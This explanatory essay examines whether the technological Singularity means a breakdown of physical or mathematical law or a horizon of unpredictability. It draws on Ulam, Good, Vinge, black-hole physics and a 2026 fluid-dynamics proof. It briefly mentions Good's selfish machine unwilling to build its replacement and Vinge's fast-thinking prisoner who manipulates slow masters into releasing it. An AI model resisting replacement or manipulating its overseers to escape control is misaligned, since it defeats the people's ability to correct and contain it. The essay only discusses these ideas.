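# Would the Singularity break the laws of physics or mathematics, and is it defined by unpredictability?

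## Where the two definitions come from

The technological Singularity is a supposed turning point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over from humans in driving progress. Most people who expect it think it will come from artificial intelligence (AI), because machines that think better than the engineers who build them would take over the engineering. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is, roughly, a point at which an equation stops giving a sensible answer. People disagree about what the name should mean when applied to history.

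Two of the competing definitions of "singularity" appear together in the online encyclopedia of Orion's Arm, a science-fiction project. Kazlev (2001), in *Singularity*, defined the word first as "a point where the known laws of mathematics or physics no longer apply", with a black hole as the example, and then as "a state impossible to predict or comprehend by those that have not attained it". This report refers to these as the first and second definitions.

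Under the first definition, a Singularity is something that happens to nature or mathematics itself, and it happens for everyone. Under the second, it depends on how an observer relates to the event, so the same event could be a Singularity for a bystander but not for a mind that has gone through it.

The contributors to Orion's Arm describe it as a collective worldbuilding project for hard science fiction, the kind that tries to stay consistent with real science. Kazlev had the original idea, but, according to Orion's Arm's *The Early Years*, it has since become a shared creation too large for any one person to take the credit. Kazlev's entry also gives a third sense, a grade of mind within the fiction, but the other two definitions are common far from Orion's Arm. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, for instance, first describes a graphed equation that veers off towards infinity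 and stops having any physical meaning, and then a technology that accelerates "off the map" into unpredictable regions. The history of both definitions starts well before anyone wrote encyclopedia entries about the Singularity.

### A conversation with von Neumann

The oldest passage in the history of these definitions is a sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a fellow mathematician and friend of twenty-five years. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed, Ulam wrote, to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

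Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, though it is weak support. Ulam put quotation marks around the sentence before it, which gives von Neumann's own words, but not around this one, so the famous phrase may be von Neumann's or Ulam's. Ulam does not date the conversation, explain what would end or why, or mention thinking machines here. In the preceding quotation, von Neumann worries that humanity's interests may change and that people may stop caring about abstract science.

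In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function of complex numbers behaves especially wildly, and both men would have known that. The term therefore fits the first definition, but the content of Ulam's sentence hardly does, because it describes the end of a way of life rather than the failure of a law of nature.

Ulam did not state the second definition, that the far side of the singularity would be unforeseeable, but a remark on the next page suggests something close to it. He thought that von Neumann's extraordinarily detailed knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, that means extending a function beyond the region where it was first known, and the method cannot pass through a singularity. Ulam called most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military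 course, "amazingly correct", though the calamity that von Neumann expected soon after the war never came. Read together, the two remarks imply that an essential singularity in history would be a place where even a very good forecaster's extrapolation fails, which is close to the second definition. But Ulam did not combine them, so it would be rash to credit von Neumann with the result.

### Machines that design machines

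The obituary gives no cause for the singularity. Irving John Good, a British statistician, supplied one, and he worked on it for years before publishing the version that is usually quoted. In an IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) observed that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

Three years later, Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If people could build that, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one equal to the baby Newton, or better, for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical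 one. Science would then develop explosively. In a note at the end, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever happened before in any science, which is a strong claim about speed but not a claim that anything becomes infinite.

The canonical statement comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

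Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the money. That guess matters because if the step from human level to well above it is cheap, machines will not stay at human level for long, and the explosion will follow soon after. Good gave no calculation for the figure, and he presented the whole paper as speculation.

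Three current terms come from this argument. People now mostly write "superintelligence" where Good wrote "ultraintelligent machine", and they use it slightly more loosely to mean an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. "Intelligence explosion" has kept Good's meaning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, explains the term in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* by quoting Good's passage. The process that drives the explosion, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, is called recursive self-improvement. Good had thought of both forms. In 1962 he conceded that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, but said people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

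None of this requires a law of physics or mathematics to fail. Good called his event an explosion, and explosions obey physical laws. The 1965 paper also contains traces of the second definition. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In his conclusions he expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He still predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a very large artificial neural network, that it would be good at language, that people would train it partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and that it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. He mentioned the difficulty of imagining the outcome only in passing, as a consequence of the explosion and not as part of a definition.

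### Vinge gives the event its name

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction novelist who taught in San Diego State University's department of mathematical sciences, connected Good's machine to Ulam's word. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short opinion column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

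The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the key passage from Vinge. He wrote that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history will then have reached a kind of singularity. He called this transition impenetrable, like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and expected that people would no longer be able to understand the world after it. He was writing partly about a problem for novelists like himself. If this was coming, they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

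Both definitions could have grown out of that passage. The centre of a black hole is the standard example of a gravitational singularity, a place where, according to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, curvature becomes infinite and beyond which the theory gives no answer. Kazlev also uses a black hole as the example for the first definition. But Vinge used the comparison to describe something our understanding cannot penetrate, and the column does not suggest that superintelligent machines would affect the laws that hold elsewhere.

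A few years later, in *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), Vinge reused nearly the same sentence. History still reaches "a kind of singularity", but he replaced the black hole with "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The knotted space-time had evidently been an image for this, or at least Vinge was willing to drop it.

Vinge (1993) made the idea famous with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could happen through computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user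 counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge began with animals, which adapt to problems but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that if we build something that runs such simulations much faster still, the new regime will differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. Progress would speed up and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, which is the runaway Good described. From the human point of view, this would throw away all the previous rules. Vinge thought it fair to call this a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

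On its most natural reading, the sentence supports the second definition, because Vinge writes about discarding "models". People make models to anticipate the world, and a model can fail badly while the laws of physics stay the same. A hasty reader could find the first definition in the sentence by taking the discarded models to be rules that the new reality replaces.

Even that may not have been the main point for Vinge. He quoted Ulam's sentence in the essay, but said that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect, whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. He said much the same to the magazine *Locus* in 2001, but added that von Neumann, too, had thought the situation would become unknowable, which goes further than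 Ulam's sentence does. Vinge also quoted Good at length in 1993, but stopped just before Good's remark about an unimaginable transformation, the line in Good's conclusions closest to the second definition. If Vinge had thought unpredictability was the whole point, he would presumably have kept that line.

But Vinge also gave both definitions together, in an interview for *Wired*. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) described a singularity as the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge replied that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow, "and that's it". The reason for calling this a singularity, he said, was that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The first part of his answer describes what happens (machines overtake us), and the second explains why the name suits it (we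 can't see past it). Anyone who remembers only the second part will think that the Singularity is, by definition, something nobody can foresee.

Some of Vinge's readers objected to this, and in 1998 they had the chance to tell him. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thirteen of the 34 wrote comments, and Vinge answered them. Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join then debated the idea for two weeks that September on an email list of the Extropians, a group of radical technology enthusiasts.

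In his answers, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He had never meant that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the name's greatest weakness was that it suggested so. His explanation clarifies what he meant by the word, but leaves open whether any law of mathematics or physics would fail if greater-than-human intelligence came to drive progress. It also leaves open whether unpredictability defines the Singularity, or whether people could foresee much of the event and it would still count as one.

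## What "known laws stop applying" could mean

Kazlev's first definition describes a point where the *known* laws of mathematics or physics no longer apply. Such a point could exist without nature becoming lawless, because the laws people have written down might not cover every case. Mathematicians and physicists have both studied places where something like this happens, and the best case for the first definition starts from those places.

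### Singularities in mathematics

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly. Some singularities are harmless. For example, (x² − 1)/(x − 1) is undefined at x = 1, where it gives 0/0, but it equals x + 1 everywhere else, so the gap can be filled by assigning the value 2 at x = 1. Mathematicians call this a removable singularity.

The function 1/x has a worse problem at 0. It grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0 from the right and falls without limit as x approaches 0 from the left, so no value can fill the gap. Such a point is called a pole. Poles are still fairly easy to handle, because multiplying 1/x by x gives 1, which has no problem at 0. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder pointed out in her blog post *What is a singularity?* (2014) that a function repaired in this way still carries much of the information in the original.

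At an essential singularity, no such repair works. The usual example is exp(−1/x), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −1/x. Written as a series, it is 1 − 1/x + 1/(2x²) − 1/(6x³) + …, with infinitely many negative powers of x, so multiplying by x, or even by x¹⁰⁰⁰, still leaves infinitely many. The function's behavior near 0 depends on the direction of approach. From the right, it approaches zero, falling to about 0.00005 at x = 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = 0.01. From the left, it grows without limit, reaching about 22,000 at x = −0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at x = −0.01. Hossenfelder mentions only the approach from the right, where the function and all its derivatives go to zero.

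If x can be a complex number, exp(−1/x) has an essential singularity at 0. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that near an essential singularity a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For exp(−1/x) the exception is 0, because no power of e equals 0. The function takes any other value w at the points x = −1/(ln w + 2πik), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any positive whole number. These points get closer to 0 as k increases, so every neighbourhood of 0 contains infinitely many of them.

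Hossenfelder thinks von Neumann meant this when, in Ulam's report, he saw "some essential singularity" ahead in history. She argues that "essential" is a technical term here, and that the point of the comparison is that someone who hits such a singularity doesn't know what happens next. A variant of the same function, equal to exp(−1/x) for positive x and 0 for all other x, shows how that could be. Its curve is smooth everywhere. A person moving along it from the left sees a flat line, with the slope and all higher derivatives equal to 0, right up to x = 0. Then the curve starts to rise, which no extrapolation from the flat part could have predicted.

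This is a rather good picture of history, but there is little evidence that von Neumann meant it beyond the word "essential" and Ulam's remark about "analytic continuation". "Essential" is also an ordinary English word, and ever-accelerating progress would fit a pole just as well. The technical reading is also awkward because mathematicians can usually continue a function *around* an isolated singularity by a detour through the complex plane, whereas history runs along a single line, with no way around.

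The laws of mathematics hold at all of these points. The rules of arithmetic imply that 1/0 has no value, because if it equalled some number y, then 0 × y would have to be 1, but 0 times any number is 0. Picard's theorem is a precise mathematical law about the worst-behaved of these points. So the mathematical half of the first definition is wrong even for the singularities that gave the Singularity its name, though the physical half is more plausible.

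### The centre of a black hole and its edge

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. An object in free fall, or a ray of light, follows a path called a geodesic, which the theory normally lets physicists trace onwards indefinitely. In the theory's black-hole solutions, however, some geodesics end. A traveller on one of them would reach its end after a finite time by their own watch, and the equations describe nothing after that. Physicists call this geodesic incompleteness. In the standard solution, the curvature also becomes infinite for every observer where the paths end, and that place is called the gravitational singularity.

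The event horizon, the boundary from within which no signal can escape, lies further out. Popular accounts of the Singularity often confuse the two. Certain quantities in the equations become infinite at the horizon, and Hossenfelder says this misled many people until physicists understood that those quantities don't correspond to anything observable. Similarly, all lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, although the ground there is ordinary. A traveller crossing the horizon would notice nothing special, but could never leave.

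General relativity also applies after a traveller crosses the horizon. It predicts how they will fall and how hard tidal forces will stretch them until they reach the singularity. In a black hole that doesn't rotate, the fall from horizon to singularity takes at most πGM/c³, where G is the gravitational constant, M the black hole's mass and c the speed of light. That is about 15 microseconds for a black hole with the Sun's mass and about a minute for one of four million solar masses, roughly the mass of the one at the centre of our galaxy.

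Hossenfelder quotes two popular sentences that annoyed her. One places the singularity at the "unknowable centre" of a black hole, where the laws of physics break down, and the other compares the technological Singularity to an event horizon that we cannot see beyond. These correspond roughly to the first and second definitions. But even the horizon is a poor image of unpredictability, because someone who stays outside can calculate much of what happens inside without being able to see it.

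A known law does stop applying at the centre of a black hole, but most physicists don't think nature itself breaks down there. According to Hossenfelder, they widely believe that the singularity doesn't exist, because it would imply a breakdown of predictability, and they expect quantum effects of gravity to remove it. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) wrote that physicists use "the singularity" in a black hole as shorthand for an unknown inner core that a more accurate theory will show not to be singular. Outsiders then take the shorthand to mean that physical infinities exist.

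This is an expectation, since no experiment has yet confirmed a quantum theory of gravity and nobody has observed the inside of a black hole. It is based mainly on physicists' experience with earlier singularities, such as Hut's example, where the outcome is well known.

### The atom that should have collapsed

Early in the twentieth century, physicists learned that an atom has a positively charged nucleus with negatively charged electrons around it. They first pictured the electrons orbiting the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. But an orbiting electron constantly changes direction, which is a form of acceleration, and in classical physics an accelerating charge gives off radiation. The electron would therefore lose energy and drop into a tighter orbit, where it would accelerate harder, radiate faster and drop faster still.

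For hydrogen, classical theory predicts that r³, where r is the radius of the electron's orbit, shrinks at a constant rate of 4R²c. Here c is the speed of light and R is the classical electron radius, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Starting from the real size of the atom, about 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, r reaches zero after roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. The laws known in 1910 therefore predict a genuine singularity at a definite time, when two point particles are at zero distance with an infinite attraction between them.

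Atoms had existed for billions of years without behaving as this model predicted. Hut says it was immediately clear that the model was wrong. Physicists did not conclude that atoms are singularities, or that nature suspends its laws inside them. Over the next few decades, they replaced the model with quantum theory, in which the electron has no planetary orbit and cannot fall below a lowest energy.

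The example partly supports the first definition, because known laws did stop applying in a regime that nobody had explored, and the world turned out to be stranger than physicists had thought. But it also undermines the definition, because the atoms themselves did not change, only physicists' understanding of them.

### A singularity in the equations for water

A more recent case, the Navier–Stokes equations, is harder to dismiss as an old mistake because people still use them every day to design aircraft, forecast weather and study blood flow. The equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid that they treat as continuous rather than made of molecules. For about ninety years nobody knew whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth forever, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time,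 which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer either way.

A smooth flow can blow up, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof found in early September by a system of about 10,000 cooperating AI agents, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), who studied the construction, state the theorem exactly in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. For any viscosity, there is a smooth force and a smooth flow that starts from rest at time 0 and keeps a finite energy throughout, but whose maximum speed grows without bound as time approaches 1.

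The flow is a whirl that spirals inwards while stretching along its axis. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of a hundred, the core becomes ten times narrower and the fluid spins slightly more than ten times faster. The speed can become infinite without infinite energy because the fast-moving core shrinks so quickly that its energy falls towards zero. The hard part was to achieve this without applying an infinite force, since a whirl of this shape on its own would need a stress that becomes singular. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, a readable account of the proof, explain that small, rapidly oscillating pulses in the fluid carry momentum in the right amounts to cancel that stress, so the remaining force is smooth.

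Many specialists had wanted an answer for a fluid with no outside force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the prize question was settled but the most important one was not. Constantin and his colleagues proved that a blow-up with the main features of OpenAI's cannot happen if the force is zero near the singular point. Their theorem does not rule out other kinds of blow-up, and on 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a paper that presents one with no force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

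Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe it where they lead to infinite speed. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (Ramani Duraiswami, 2026) estimates where they would fail. If a whirl one centimetre in radius, turning at one metre per second, collapses as in the proof, the water is moving at 10 metres per second or a little more by the time the core is about a millimetre in radius, and the pressure on the axis has dropped by one atmosphere. Bubbles of vapour then form, as they do in the vortices that trail from ship propellers, and the equations no longer fit because they assume a liquid of constant density. In air, the whirl would reach the speed of sound at a radius of about 30 micrometres, and the assumption of constant density would fail there too.

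These are order-of-magnitude figures from a study Duraiswami did in four days with an AI system, but the margin is very large. OpenAI suggested in its announcement that past the breakdown one would have to follow the fluid particle by particle. Duraiswami estimates that the equations fail long before that, while the core is still millions of times wider than a molecule and the flow differs by only about 5% from an ordinary collapsing whirl.

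A proof of smoothness would not have changed how water behaves either. It would have shown that the equations never lead from a smooth start to an infinite speed. But the equations leave out bubbles, which would still form at a core radius of a millimetre. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, that the equations have a "regime of validity", and engineers mostly work well inside it. So when an AI system found a true singularity in a known law of physics in September 2026, the behaviour of water did not change.

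### Nature, theories, or models of history

When someone defines the Singularity as a point where known laws no longer apply, then, they could be making any of several claims.

The phrase could mean that the laws of nature stop holding. None of the examples above supports this. Evidence for it would also be hard to identify, because if matter began to behave differently after some date, physicists would look for a wider law that covered both periods and conclude that the old one had been incomplete. The idea makes even less sense for mathematics, since a theorem follows from its axioms regardless of what happens in the world or who is thinking about it.

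A more sensible claim is that our best theories will prove wrong under some conditions people have not yet reached. This is the strongest form of the first definition, and the word "known" suggests it. Hut recommends a thought experiment by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who imagined bringing Isaac Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone. The laws Newton knew could not explain the chips inside it. To him, the known laws would have stopped applying, and he could not have told whether he was seeing new physics or magic. A superintelligence might put humans in the same position if it found the theory that replaces general relativity inside black holes and then learned to build things with it.

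The Singularity might lead to new physics, but that makes a bad definition because either could happen without the other. Known laws failed in this sense between about 1900 and 1930, when physicists worked out quantum theory, and nobody thinks the Singularity took place then. Machines could also overtake people in every kind of thinking, and take over making progress, using only physics already in textbooks.

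The remaining claim is that our models of *history* will fail. On this view, we could no longer rely on expectations such as the assumption that people will go on making the important discoveries. Vinge meant this, and he was fairly clear about it in his 1998 replies. He denied that anything becomes infinite, and he told one commentator, Damien Broderick, that he had wanted the word "singularity" partly to convey a "prediction horizon", the time beyond which a given observer can no longer make useful forecasts. He even liked "the transcendence" as a replacement because nobody would take it to mean a quantity becoming infinite, though he worried that it sounded religious.

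Vinge did allow a slight possibility of new physics. He told another commentator, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, that some of the barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions. He did not expect superhuman minds to be able to compute with infinite numbers or work out first causes, but he said such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him. He treated them as possible surprises, in a different category of progress from the one he was writing about, and his Singularity did not depend on them.

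He explained the name again in April 2005, in a talk at a conference of USENIX, an association of computer-systems specialists. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules profoundly change, a step of progress different in quality from earlier ones, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He took from physics the idea that what comes afterwards is intrinsically less knowable or predictable than earlier advances. In context, the phrase about rules changing plainly refers to the rules of technological progress, though on its own it could be mistaken for the first definition. The wording on predictability is milder than the "completely unknowable" he had given *Wired* ten years earlier.

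### Whether the word is a mistake

If Vinge meant only that models of history would fail, it is unclear why he borrowed a word from mathematics and physics. Hossenfelder thought he shouldn't have, because real singularities have "nothing, really" to do with the technological one. She counted about 17 definitions of the technological Singularity and found that none involved a singularity in the mathematical or physical sense. She also saw no reason to think that the laws of physics, or predictability in principle, would break down in the next few decades. But she allowed that prediction might become impossible in practice, since it is hard to see how anyone could predict an artificial intelligence without already having something more powerful.

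A reader she addresses as Xerxes replied in the comments that she was being uncharitable, and offered a better analogy than most published ones. If we could measure technology, and better technology sped up further progress, the equation for its growth might give an infinite value at a finite date. This could happen, for instance, if each AI system built its successor faster than the last and the time between generations shrank to zero. That would be a real mathematical singularity. But infinite technology is not really possible, so the infinity would mean that our theory of technological progress had broken down, just as the infinity inside a black hole means that general relativity has.

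Hossenfelder answered that if a theory of progress diverges, "you've left its regime of applicability", and that her complaint was about the word, not the idea. This concedes more than she seems to have noticed, because she and most other physicists think the singularity in a black hole is also a case of a theory leaving its regime. The comparison holds on that point, so "nothing, really" is too strong.

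It is weaker on another point, which neither of them raised. Physicists take the singularity in general relativity seriously because the theory has passed very precise tests everywhere else, so the place where it fails probably marks something new in nature. There is no theory of technological progress with a record like that. If a rough curve through a few data points runs off to infinity, the likeliest explanation is that somebody drew the wrong curve. Hut objected to the technological Singularity on these grounds, saying that one cannot extend an exponential trend beyond the range where it is valid. (An exponential never reaches infinity at any finite date, in fact. Only steeper curves do.)

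Another commenter under the same post set the equations aside and wrote that von Neumann's point was about *social* predictability. At any time in the past 50,000 years, the commenter argued, people could be confident that their descendants would eat, talk, pair up, have children, fall ill and die, whereas after a technological Singularity nobody could be confident of any of it. This version requires no infinity and no failure of physics. But it is a claim about what people can foresee, so anyone who uses it to defend the first definition has switched to the second.

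## The case for defining the Singularity by unpredictability

Kazlev's second definition makes the Singularity a state that no one can "predict or comprehend" without attaining it. A person can lack one of these abilities and have the other. Vinge liked to use the example of Mark Twain, who could not have foreseen the twenty-first century. Vinge thought that if a time machine brought Twain here, he could understand our world within a day or two if someone explained it to him. A dog can often predict what it does not comprehend. It may know that its owner will come through the door at six without any idea of what a job is. Vinge's other example was a goldfish, which can neither predict nor comprehend human affairs, even with an explanation.

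People who define the Singularity by unpredictability usually mean that we will be unable to understand the world after it. In 1987, Vinge described "a place where extrapolation breaks down" and the world passes "beyond our understanding", in a passage reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he said the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called later events as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical, "almost by definition", for anyone with a Singularity ahead.

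Vinge kept superhuman intelligence as the definition and unknowability as the reason for the name. He still did so in an interview that Socrates (2012) reported in *The Singularity and Schools*. Others made unknowability the definition. Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the "Event Horizon" school, named Vinge as its advocate, and held that the word "Singularity" originally meant this. In his account, the school's core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future far weirder than most science fiction, and its strong claim is that the future after that is "absolutely unpredictable". A future can be very weird and still partly foreseeable, so Kazlev's wording depends on something close to the strong claim. Four arguments point towards the strong claim.

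### The novelist's wall

Vinge came to the idea through his own fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters raise to human level by linking it to a computer. He never wrote the important story, a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge wrote that he had been extrapolating technology straightforwardly and found himself falling into an abyss.

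His 1983 column had already warned other novelists of this trouble. In 1993 Vinge wrote that authors of hard science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put such fantasies millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable, and soon. Galactic empires had once looked like something only posthumans would build, and now even interplanetary ones did. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

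1. A writer who wants to depict the future honestly has to work out where present technology leads.
2. Within decades, it leads to minds greater than the writer's own.
3. A writer cannot work out what such minds would think, want or do.
4. Therefore, no writer can honestly depict the future more than a few decades ahead.

The best evidence for this is that imaginative novelists keep finding ways to avoid showing the Singularity itself. Vinge told Blaschke about two of his own workarounds. One, which also appears in the 1983 column, is a huge disaster that sets technology back. The other is the "Zones" of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which let him restrict progress as much as a story requires. The SF Encyclopedia lists more examples. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters skip the Singularity in suspended animation and find everyone else gone. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, characters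 who have stayed recognisably human watch it from outside.

But a novel needs more detail than a forecast. A demographer can estimate a city's population in 2050 without being able to write a conversation between two of its residents. The argument therefore supports a specific, practical kind of unpredictability, in which human writers cannot portray posthuman life in convincing detail for human readers. Vinge told Blaschke only that realistic stories of this kind are "very hard" to write, since neither he nor his audience is posthuman. Later writers turned this difficulty into a definition. An essay in the magazine Reactor complained that most new science fiction must either explain why no Singularity has happened or portray people who are "by definition beyond our comprehension".

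### The stronger chess player

Why should a writer be unable to work out what a greater mind would do? Suppose a novelist invents a chess champion and wants to print the games. The novelist has to choose the champion's moves, and without help they will be no better than the moves the novelist can find. Yudkowsky made the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. With its steps written out, the argument is a proof by contradiction:

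1. Suppose you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position.
2. You could then make each predicted move yourself, and so play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. But Deep Blue plays better than you.
4. Therefore, you cannot predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position.

If we replace chess with thinking in general, and Deep Blue with a superintelligence, the conclusion is that people cannot predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. Yudkowsky described the strong claim without endorsing it, and gave its last step as "thus the future after the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable". This step is much larger than the others because it goes from an agent's individual moves to everything that happens afterwards.

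In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty of predicting a better player by imagining a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky could guess either player's next move only by looking for the move that seemed best to him, a weaker player, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both men. He would not be able to see Kasparov's greater skill in individual moves.

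Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a competent adult knows the best moves, so a superintelligence could not play better and its play would hold few surprises. The argument also assumes that people make the prediction without machine help. A reader commented under the Arbital page that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. That is correct in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone who checked one position a second, day and night, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

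Deep Blue's moves are unpredictable in practice to anyone who plays worse than it does and has to predict them in a reasonable time. A second Deep Blue could predict them quite well.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the argument in general form. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. He did not rule out predictions that are better than chance. He suggested, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the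 agent.

The proof depends on the assumption that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system is as smart as that system. By that standard, a clerk who worked through Deep Blue's program on paper would count as a chess genius. The assumption is more convincing if being smart includes reaching the decisions unaided and in time, but then the proof limits only what people can predict in practice. Yampolskiy also cites a limit in principle, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem applies to programs regardless of how intelligent they are, so it can't mark the point where machines overtake people.

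Chess also gives little support to the claim that we could not *comprehend* a superintelligence. An amateur who could never have found a grandmaster's move can often follow it once a commentator explains it. Arbital has a separate term for failures of comprehension, "cognitive uncontainability", which applies to an agent when people cannot imagine everything it might do. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, though the novice knows it won't knock the board over. Yampolskiy quotes a stronger version, in which the agent wins by means that people would not understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the powers of the twentieth, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, and the gap might be far larger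 with a different kind of brain.

### Goldfish, dogs and people

Vinge's comparison with animals covers both halves of the definition at once:

1. A goldfish can neither predict nor comprehend human affairs, and no explanation could change that.
2. Superhuman minds will exceed ours by about as much as ours exceed a goldfish's.
3. Therefore, we can neither predict nor comprehend superhuman affairs, and no explanation could change that.

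Vinge was still using the goldfish comparison in 2008, when he told an interviewer that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published the interview after his death. He was not exact about the size of the gap, though. In a message to the Extropians' list on 19 September 1998, he said the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added "or a goldfish" in brackets with a smiley. The choice of animal matters because a chimpanzee can learn a good deal about its keepers' habits.

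Whether the second premise is plausible depends on the kind of superhuman mind. In 1993 Vinge distinguished two kinds. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like ours that runs faster. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that led to release. The masters would think too slowly to predict in practice what the prisoner would do next. But the prisoner's thoughts would be ordinary human thoughts, and with enough time the masters could follow a record of them.

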